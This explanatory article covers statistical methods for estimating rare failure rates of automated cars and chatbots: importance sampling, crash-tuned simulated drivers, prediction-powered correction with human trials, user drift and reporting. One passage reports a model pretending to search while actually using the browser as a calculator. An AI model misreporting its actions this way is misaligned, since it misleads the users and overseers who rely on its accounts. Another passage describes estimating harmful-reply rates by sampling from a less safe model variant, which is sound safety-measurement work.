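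Even accurate tables can give the wrong number of crashes, because recordings contain so few crashes. Liu and colleagues add human error separately. At every step, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The driver may then change lanes into that vehicle or, if it is oncoming, turn left across its path.

Liu and colleagues take their error categories from a US study of crash causes: 41% recognition errors, 33% decision errors, 11% performance errors and 7% related to sleep. Overlooking a neighbor is a natural way to represent a recognition error, but it fits less well for a driver who sees the oncoming car and misjudges its speed.

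They then tune the errors to real crash statistics. The program estimates how many crashes of each type each error causes, then looks for a factor for each error that brings the simulated crashes as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose that, over a certain simulated distance, overlooking the car ahead causes 120 rear-end crashes, and overlooking a car alongside causes 30 rear-end crashes and 100 sideswipes. Over the same distance, real drivers have 165 rear-end crashes and 50 sideswipes. A factor of 0.5 for the second error leaves 50 sideswipes and 15 rear-end crashes. The first error must then cause the other 150 rear-end crashes, which requires a factor of 1.25.

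Crashes do not rise exactly in proportion to errors, so Liu and colleagues limit each factor to between 0.5 and 2, rerun the simulation and repeat the adjustment.

### Different drivers or one driver repeated

In traffic of this kind, each driver's behavior varies from moment to moment, but there are few lasting differences between drivers. Yan and colleagues pooled everyone's actions in the same tables, and as Liu and colleagues describe the errors, the probability of each depends on its type and not on the driver, so the simulation contains many copies of one error-prone driver.

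Pooling also loses the correlation between dangerous habits, just as drawing each trait independently does. If the people who tailgate also tend to look away, too few simulated drivers will do both at once. Tuning can bring the number of rear-end crashes back up, but only by making every driver inattentive instead of a few. Moving away from a car that has already tailgated it would make an agent safer on a real road but help it little in the simulation.

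The recordings could have supported a better method, in which a tester draws a habitual error rate for each simulated driver at the start of a run. In one of the two datasets, 108 people each drove an instrumented car for six weeks, long enough to estimate personal habits. If the test included a larger share of careless drivers than real traffic does, the weight of a run with a careless driver would also have to be multiplied by the real share of such drivers divided by their share in the test.

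### Choosing the car to make dangerous

Liu and colleagues change one car at a time, and only when a crash with the agent is possible, because making every driver reckless would produce chaos and unusable weights. Their program scores each nearby car by multiplying the probability of every action by the estimated chance that the action would lead to a crash, then adding up the results. A car level with the agent might have a one-in-1,000 chance of cutting in, with a 50% chance of a crash if it does, for a score of 0.0005. A car ahead might have a one-in-500 chance of braking hard, with a 5% chance of a crash if it does, for a score of 0.0001. The program would then make the car alongside more likely to cut in and leave the other cars' probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues call the result a *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*.

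The agent under test is a black box, so the program cannot determine in advance how likely the agent is to crash. Instead, the program estimates this likelihood using a *surrogate*, a model of human driving that takes the agent's place.

The weight of a run is again a likelihood ratio:

weight = product over all steps of (ordinary probability of the action / probability in the test)

If the program raises the chance of the cut-in from 1/1,000 to 1/4, the ratio for a cut-in is 0.001/0.25, or 0.004, and a crash in that run counts as 0.004 of a crash. When the car stays in its lane, the ratio is 0.999/0.75, or about 1.33. Cars whose behavior the program doesn't change have a ratio of 1, so they don't affect the run's weight. If the same run also included a red-light violation the program had made 1,000 times more likely, the crash would count as 0.000004 of a crash.

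Liu and colleagues describe the new probabilities as a weighted average of the ordinary ones and ones proportional to danger. Their printed formula leaves out the ordinary probabilities and multiplies the rest by 3,000. This cannot give valid probabilities, so the formula is not usable as printed.

### Testing competence and estimating a crash rate

Liu and colleagues use this method only for their *Driving Intelligence Test*, which estimates how often the agent crashes over whole trips. Their separate *Behavioral Competency Test* checks whether the agent can handle particular situations, such as a car cutting in.

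The cut-in test is based on 11,701 examples from recorded traffic. Each possible case is rated by comparing how hard a following car would have to brake with how hard people braked in real cut-ins. A case is high-risk if fewer than 1% of drivers braked that hard, and cases in which a crash is unavoidable are left out. The test covers the remaining range with 36 cases, spaced more closely where the risk is high. It does not account for how often each case happens on real roads, so the share of failed cases is not a crash rate. The agent faces each case three times and fails the whole competency if it collides in any run.

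Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to a pass, but they assume that an agent that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. Their own results include an exception in a small roundabout, where the tested software froze only when another car entered at one particular position relative to it. A test with a few dozen cases could easily miss that position.

### What the tests found

In the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the university's test track in Ann Arbor. It passed 6 of 14 competencies. It failed the test with pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, hitting them in 79% of cases, and it also failed unprotected left turns, although it collided in under 3% of those cases. It passed the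 cut-in test but overreacted in about 80% of cases, and unexpected hard braking can cause a rear-end crash.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, the system drove about 3,500 laps and crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. Liu and colleagues put the rate for human drivers in Michigan at 3.00 per million miles, about a thousand times lower. The laps also exposed faults that a developer could fix without knowing the crash rate. One was the roundabout freeze, which the Autoware team corrected. In another, the software stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

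The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, almost exactly the real rate. The method tunes the error rates to crash statistics, so this match is mainly evidence that the tuning worked, and weaker evidence that the drivers would behave realistically around an automated car. The Autoware result also does not test the method where crashes are rare and testers need it most. With crashes occurring every 332 miles on average, ordinary simulation would produce 100 of them in about 33,000 miles.

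The comparison with people also depends on which human crash rate is used. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the simulator, estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware.Universe. It called this about 2,000 times the human rate, which it put at 1.86 per million miles. With the newer human figure, the ratio would be about 1,400. Autoware is far worse than people on either figure, but an agent that crashed 2.5 times per million miles would count as safer than a human driver only on the newer one.

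Autoware's true rate could be higher, because Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact position of every object, which eliminated errors from its cameras and sensors. They also name realistic human behavior over long periods as an unsolved problem.

On the real track, they tested two cars. A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, both on low robotic platforms. It passed all ten cases. A Lincoln running Autoware drove on an otherwise empty track while a computer fed it the positions of virtual cars. It had several kinds of crash, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light. These trials show that the tests work with real vehicles, but there were far too few to estimate a crash rate for either car.

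### Starting from recorded crashes

A simulated driver may be dangerous in an unrealistic way. People often brake or swerve before a real crash, but in many simulations the other car accelerates into the agent. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes CrashSim, which uses recorded crashes to correct this.

CrashSim starts with an ordinary traffic scene. A model that processes images and text picks a car that could plausibly cause trouble, taking into account how common each type of crash is. CrashSim then finds a similar case in a small library of reconstructed crashes and fits that crash's timing and relative motion to the new scene. A diffusion model generates the cars' paths. In real crashes, the emergency response took up 32% of the sequence that Peng, Guo and colleagues analyzed, compared with 22% in CrashSim's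 crashes and 12% without the library.

CrashSim also comes close to the real mix of crash types. The distance between the simulated and real mixes was 0.093, meaning about 9% of simulated crashes would have to change type to match. Without the model that reads the scene, the distance was 0.281. Lane-change crashes remain too common because the original scenes contain many cars in adjacent lanes.

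Peng, Guo and colleagues used CrashSim to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes and tested five driving planners on it. On a normalized scale, the gap between the best and worst planner grew from 0.08 in ordinary scenes to 0.58 in dangerous ones. The set is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but matching the mix of crash types is not enough to produce a crash rate per mile. A tester would also need to know how often each dangerous situation arises, including the times when everyone avoids a crash. A library of human crashes also leaves out situations that people handle easily but an agent might not.

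### When the weights mislead

Importance sampling can go wrong with no warning in the results. Weighting cannot correct for behavior that never occurs in the test, just as it cannot correct for missing kinds of user. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* with a simulated car overtaking two others. They chose the dangerous moments using a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car under test. Situations that were harmless for the surrogate but dangerous for the tested car rarely came up, and the estimated crash rate never reached the true rate.

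Yang and colleagues solved this by averaging three surrogates with different driving styles. The estimate then agreed with ordinary simulation for all three cars they tested. Testing one car took about 4.5 million runs instead of 123 million, and 2.8 million when they adapted the mix of surrogates to that car. This speed-up of 28 to 44 times is far below the 1,000 to 100,000 times that Sun and colleagues report for their simulator. Testers should therefore not expect the same gain everywhere.

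A simpler safeguard is to use ordinary traffic in some runs. If 10% of runs do so, and the tester calculates the weights for the combined set, everything that can happen in the naturalistic environment can also happen in the test, and no weight can exceed 10. However, this cannot add behavior that the naturalistic environment lacks. Yan and colleagues used only recordings made in daylight on dry roads, at speeds of 20 to 40 meters per second, so their tables contain no information about how people drive on ice.

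A few enormous weights can also dominate the estimate and make it unreliable, as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out. Suppose 1,000 runs produce 50 failures with a weight of 0.001 and one with a weight of 40. The estimated failure rate is 4.0%, but without that single run it would be 0.005%. Testers can check for this by calculating the effective number of failures:

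effective number = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

It is about 1 for those 51 failures and about 667 for the service agent's 1,670 failures, which is plenty. The check covers only failures that occurred.

Long runs make the problem worse because the ratios multiply. Suppose a simulator changes the probabilities only slightly, so that the ratio at each step is either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. The average weight is exactly 1, but after 2,000 steps (200 seconds at ten steps per second), the typical run has a weight of about 0.00004, and a handful of runs hold nearly all the total weight. It therefore helps to change the probabilities for only one car, and only at critical moments.

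The weights also assume that people will behave around the agent as they did in the recordings. Drivers may, for instance, cut in front of an automated car more often because they expect it to give way. If cut-ins cause 40% of an agent's crashes and become 50% more common, its crash rate rises by 20%, and weights based on the recordings won't reflect that increase.

The recordings also contain few reactions to an agent that drives unlike a person, which is a problem for learned traffic models too. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, a car cut in front of the agent, which braked to a stop and then pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it, though a real driver might have avoided the collision.

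### Why conversations lack these weights

To use the same method with a simulated customer, a tester would have to know how likely a real person is to send a particular message at a particular point in a conversation. This probability is the numerator of the likelihood ratio, and nobody knows it. Mehri and colleagues note that researchers have only samples of conversations and cannot observe the distribution of real users' behavior directly. The denominator is available because a language model playing a customer assigns a probability to every word it writes.

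Human behavior is easier to count in driving than in conversation, because a few numbers describe a driving situation and similar situations keep recurring. At ten measurements per second, 8,200 hours of driving provide nearly 300 million measurements. But a conversation hardly ever repeats another word for word after the first few messages.

For the agent's side of the conversation, by contrast, a developer can calculate how likely any particular reply is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample replies from a deliberately less safe version of a model and reweight them to estimate how often the original would respond harmfully to the same request. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original repeatedly. Checking only a model's most likely reply can miss these failures. One small Llama model gave a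 harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) likewise estimates the failure rate for one fixed prompt. Neither method estimates how many people will send that prompt or how they will phrase it. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

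### Partial substitutes

Testers can avoid modeling users' messages by taking them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast of how often the model would reply badly after release.

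The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured later. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The model used the browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, compared with a forecast of 1.7. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

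This method replays logs but stops after a single reply, so the user never reacts to the new model. That avoids unrealistic reactions but misses harm that builds up over a conversation. It can also miss rare failures, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling.

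Importance sampling would work here because the tester chooses which recorded conversations to use and so knows each one's probability of selection. Suppose a filter flags 1% of conversations as possible crises, and the tester samples a million conversations, half of them flagged. Flagged conversations get a weight of 0.02 and the others 1.98. If the one-in-10-million failure happens only in flagged conversations, the tester can expect to see five cases instead of 0.1. A poor filter would make the estimate less precise but not biased, because every conversation still has a chance of selection. However, finding half a million flagged conversations would require a log of about 50 million.

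Testers without access to a company's logs can use a public collection of conversations such as WildChat. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

Another substitute is to weight whole personas instead of messages. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that learns how often to use each persona so that the simulated answers match those of a target population. In their own experiments, Na, Zhu and colleagues built profiles from people's behavior in economic games and chose the ones that best reproduced human results. These profiles also helped under new rules for the same type of game, but in another type, predictions were sometimes worse with a profile than without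 one. Weights fitted to everyday conversations could similarly fail for people in a crisis.

For some dangerous behavior, testers will have neither logs nor credible weights. For example, the vulnerable users in SIM-VAIL were told to steer the chatbot toward failure, and nobody knows how often real patients do the same. Such a test resembles the competency test for cars. Testers can still calculate how common the behavior would have to be to matter. If an agent seriously harms 10% of the people who behave in a certain way, and the developer will accept no more than one such harm per million conversations, the behavior can occur in at most one conversation in 100,000. Clinicians or crisis line staff may be able to judge whether the behavior is that rare, even if they can't give an exact figure.

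## Combining simulation with human trials and reporting the result

Suppose a simulator puts a service agent's failure rate at 1.85%, and the tester suspects that the true rate is higher. A trial with a few hundred customers can measure the gap, and the tester can add it to the simulated rate:

corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (human outcome − simulated outcome)

The average runs over pairs of sessions. In each pair, a customer and a simulated customer bring the same task to the same agent, and the outcome is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds. In an invented trial, 400 randomly chosen customers complete one session each:

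| | Simulated session failed | Simulated session succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human session failed | 6 | 14 |
| Human session succeeded | 2 | 378 |

The agent failed with 20 people and 8 simulated customers. The average difference is 12/400, or 3 points, so the corrected rate is 4.85%. Most of the 400 differences are zero and a few are 1 or −1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the simulated rate comes from 10,000 conversations, the standard error is

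√(0.2²/400 + 0.0185 × 0.9815/10,000) ≈ 0.0101

and the 95% interval runs from about 2.9% to 6.8%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 400 pairs, so running more simulations would hardly narrow it.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this method for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages, which they call the *difference estimator*. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends it to language models that play personas.

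### How much the simulation adds

The 400 human sessions alone give a failure rate of 5.0%, with an interval of 2.9% to 7.1%. Without a simulator, the tester would need about 475 human sessions to match the precision of the corrected estimate, so the 10,000 simulated conversations replace only about 75 human sessions.

The reduction in human sessions depends on how well the simulator predicts which sessions will fail. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), predictions reduce the number of human sessions needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of their correlation with the real outcomes. In the example, the correlation is 0.46, so a tester could reduce the number of human sessions by at most about 21%.

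A poor simulator can make the estimate less precise. If the 8 simulated failures had all come in sessions where the agent succeeded with the person, the average difference would still be 3 points, but the interval would widen to 2.3–7.4%. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the simulated outcomes by a weight between 0 and 1, which it estimates from the data. With a weight of 0, the simulated outcomes don't affect the estimate. The best weight in the original example is about 0.7.

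Badithela and colleagues saved 20% to 25% of their real trials when the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7. In one experiment, they placed objects at four starting positions, one of them harder than the rest. When they left out the hard position, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05 and the simulation saved no real trials. The simulation had apparently predicted little except that the hard position was harder. A simulated customer could likewise separate hard tasks from easy ones without predicting which easy tasks will go wrong.

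Averaging several simulated runs for each real one reduces the noise. Badithela and colleagues used 20 slightly different starting positions for each real position.

### What the correction assumes

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three assumptions. In a test of an agent, they amount to the following:

- The people in the trial are a random sample of the people the agent will serve.
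- The developers built the simulator without using data from the trial.
- The tester has the information needed to simulate every case.

The correction can work even if the simulator is badly wrong, because the pairs measure its average error. But the pairs must use the same simulator settings as the 10,000 conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics and description of their own values, so that every person had a simulated twin. If a tester did this only for the pairs, the correction would measure the twins' error and miss errors in the original simulator's mix of customers.

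The correction also cannot account for people who stayed away from the trial. Song and colleagues tested this with house prices by making expensive homes 2 to 10 times as likely to enter the sample of known prices. Every method they tried gave biased results, including one that ignored the predictions. If angry customers refuse to take part in a trial, both the human rate and the corrected rate will be wrong.

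The formula can also understate uncertainty when failures are rare. If the agent succeeded in all 400 pairs, the estimated standard deviation would be zero, and the formula would give the correction no uncertainty. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that a related method's intervals missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events. With no failures in 400 human sessions, the tester should instead report the upper 95% bound on the failure rate, about 0.75%.

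The formula also treats sessions as independent. If 100 people complete four sessions each and outcomes for the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is about 26% larger than with 400 people completing one session each.

### Choosing people by group and difficulty

A random sample of 400 customers contains about 40 hostile ones if their real share is 10%. The tester can do better by fixing the number of people from each group in advance, then weighting each group's result by its real share. For a fixed total, the estimate is most precise when each group's number is proportional to

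population weight × standard deviation of the outcome in that group

This rule is called *Neyman allocation*. With the failure rates from the earlier example (1%, 5% and 30%), the standard deviations are about 0.10, 0.22 and 0.46.

| Sampling method | Clear | Terse | Hostile | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 240 | about 120 | about 40 | ±2.2 points |
| In proportion to real shares | 240 | 120 | 40 | ±2.0 points |
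| Neyman allocation | 140 | 153 | 107 | ±1.7 points |

The tester needs failure rates to set these numbers and can take a first guess from the simulator. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, which used existing human judgments of AI answers to test ways of choosing a small sample of them. For one question-answering system, the automatic scores were almost perfect in one band of answers, so the sampling rule cut the sample there from 25 answers to 5. People had accepted only 77% of the answers in that band, and the mean squared error of the overall estimate rose by 72%. For another system, a similar rule halved the error. Setting a minimum number of people per group guards against such an increase in error.

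The simulator's error can change direction between moderate and hard tasks, as it did in *Lost in Simulation*. A trial with only moderate tasks would then produce the wrong correction for hard ones. The tester can group tasks by how often the agent fails them in simulation and give people tasks from every group.

Proportional sampling may make the correction unnecessary. After Liu, Zou and colleagues sampled proportionally from ten bands of automatic scores, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They sampled finished answers, and live sessions are noisier, but proportional sampling is simpler and a sensible place to start.

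### Keeping the trial out of the simulator

Suppose a developer sees the 3-point gap and rewrites the simulator's prompt until the simulator matches the 400 human sessions. The average difference in those sessions is now close to zero, but part of the improvement comes from fitting the quirks of these particular people, so the corrected estimate will look more precise than it is.

Song and colleagues measured this effect using the house prices. They trained a prediction model on 2,000 homes and then used 1,000 of the same homes to correct it. For three of the four quantities they estimated, their 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time. When the model had not seen the homes used for the correction, the intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended.

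The simplest solution is to use some participants to improve the simulator and others to correct it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method that uses every participant for both. The tester divides the participants into, for example, five groups and builds five versions of the simulator, each from four of the groups. The tester then compares each version only with the group left out of building it.

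A new version of the agent needs new human sessions too, because the simulator's error depends on what the agent does. For example, if the new version asks more questions, impatient customers may leave, and a simulator that portrays them as patient would miss this.

### When a human trial would be dangerous

Testers can't ask people to step in front of a car, but they can compare simulation and reality on something harmless that is related to the danger. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 138 real drives through intersections, reconstructed each one in a simulator, and recorded how close the car came to another vehicle. Adding another 781 simulated drives made their estimate of the average closest distance as precise as one from 807 real drives.

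The simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995, partly because the same driving software controlled the car in both cases and the simulator rebuilt the recorded scene. New software that drove differently would probably lower the correlation. The average distance also does not show the crash rate, because that depends on the few drives with almost no distance left. Luo and colleagues concede that their focus on averages may miss safety-critical behavior.

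People can help test a chatbot by reading conversations instead of having them. In a pilot for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), nine people read recorded conversations between an assistant and a simulated user, and judged whether they would have stopped where the simulated user did. Clinicians could similarly judge whole conversations between a chatbot and a simulated patient, as the doctors did with single exchanges from SIM-VAIL. However, a calm reader may not know what they would do in a crisis.

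### When two agents meet different users

Giving two agents the same simulated users makes a comparison more precise, but the same persona can still produce different users, because the language model fills in missing details using hints from the conversation. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls this *user drift*. In its example, two health coaches talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. The model may portray him as a serious athlete when one coach uses technical language, and as less active when the other speaks in general terms. A real man's activity level would already be set before either conversation began.

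Drift can make equally safe agents appear to differ in safety. Suppose both versions of an agent fail with 10% of beginners and 2% of experts. The old version uses plain language, and 70% of its simulated users start acting like beginners. The new version uses jargon, and only 30% do.

old version: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%

new version: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

The new version looks 3.2 points safer, although it would make no difference to any real user.

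To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something the agent could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call this a *negative control outcome*. The researchers ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next. They then compare the answers under the two conditions using the *total variation distance*:

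distance = ½ Σ |share giving the answer with agent 1 − share giving it with agent 2|

In the example, asking about experience would give a distance of ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The distance is rarely zero even without drift, because samples differ by chance. A tester can find out how much of the distance is due to chance by running the same agent twice and comparing the two batches.

Lin and colleagues tested six language models in three settings. In one, simulated people answered a survey question about illegal immigration after reading a statement that favored one answer. In the other two, they discussed a book or film with an agent that was biased for or against it. The personas specified only age and sex. In most cases, the answers to the control questions differed substantially between conditions, so changing a scenario can cause drift just as changing an agent can. In the film setting,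 the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted, perhaps because they infer less from the conversation.

The remedy is to write the missing facts into the persona. After a first round, the researchers asked the simulated users under both conditions about further traits. For each persona, they picked one of the answers at random and added it to the persona under both conditions in the next round. They added two traits at a time and measured the distance again.

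In the survey, drift fell over the rounds, but general facts such as income and education at first increased it for several models. Facts related to the question, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, helped more. Results in the conversations were mixed, and one model barely improved. The estimated effect of the statement or agent changed in the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted it.

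Lin and colleagues did not run the same experiments with people, so a settled estimate could still be wrong. Testers should also be careful about which facts they fix. One of the added traits was the user's general mood that day, which a real conversation can change. In a test of whether a chatbot makes people feel worse, fixing the mood would hide any harm.

A human trial of each agent removes the effect of drift from the corrected rates, because real participants' traits don't change during the trial. Without a human trial, a developer comparing two agents should at least specify the traits most likely to affect failure and check afterward that the simulated users still match them.

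### A report for one test

Song and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a corrected estimate beside the result from human data alone, and explain where the prediction model came from. A safety report should also give the failure rate for each group and the assumptions behind the total. The report below covers the invented service agent, now called agent A, which fails if it cancels or refunds the wrong order.

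| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 10,000 conversations, with a simulator built from last year's logs and no data from the trial |
| Human trial | 400 customers chosen at random, one session each on a test account, sorted into groups by their past conversations |
| Overall failure rate | Corrected: 4.85% (2.9% to 6.8%). People only: 5.0% (2.9% to 7.1%). Simulation only: 1.85% |
| Clear customers | 2 of 240, or 0.8% (0.2% to 3.0%) |
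| Terse customers | 6 of 120, or 5% (2.3% to 10.5%) |
| Worst group: hostile customers | 12 of 40, or 30% (18% to 45%) |
| Assumed weights | 60% clear, 30% terse, 10% hostile, from one month of logs |
| Other weights | 3.6% if hostile customers make up 5% of the total, 7.8% if they make up 20% |
| Other counterpart models | Two more models gave 1.2% and 4.0% before correction, 4.9% and 5.2% after |
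| Ranking against agent B | A did better in simulation (1.85% against 2.36%). B did better with people (3.5% of another 400 customers against 5.0%). The 1.5-point difference has an interval of −1.3 to 4.3, so the ranking is unsettled |
| User drift between A and B | Distance of 0.05 on shopping experience, compared with 0.04 between two batches with the same agent |
| People not represented | Customers under 18, people who do not write in English, and anyone who declined to take part |

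The intervals for the three groups are Wilson intervals, which *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* also uses because they work well for small samples and rates near zero. The usual formula would put the lower limit for clear customers below zero.

This report gives the developer two reasons to run another trial. First, 40 hostile customers are too few to estimate the worst group's failure rate precisely. Neyman allocation would include 107, which would narrow the interval to about 22% to 39% if the rate stayed the same. Second, the developer cannot yet choose between A and B. The three counterpart models' estimates differ widely before the correction and hardly at all after it. The corrected estimates agree mainly because they all rely on the same 400 people, so their agreement is not independent evidence that 5% is right.

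A summary of this test could easily claim too much. The third claim below concerns a different harm, which never occurred in the trial.

| Claims too much | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "The agent cancels or refunds the wrong order in only 1.85% of conversations." | "The agent made this error in 1.85% of simulated conversations. After correction with 400 customer sessions, the estimate is 4.85% (95% interval 2.9% to 6.8%)." |
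| "The agent is safe for every kind of customer." | "The agent failed with 12 of 40 hostile customers. The trial included nobody under 18 and nobody who writes in another language." |
| "The agent does not reveal customers' addresses." | "The agent revealed no address in 400 customer sessions. The true rate could be as high as about 0.75%." |
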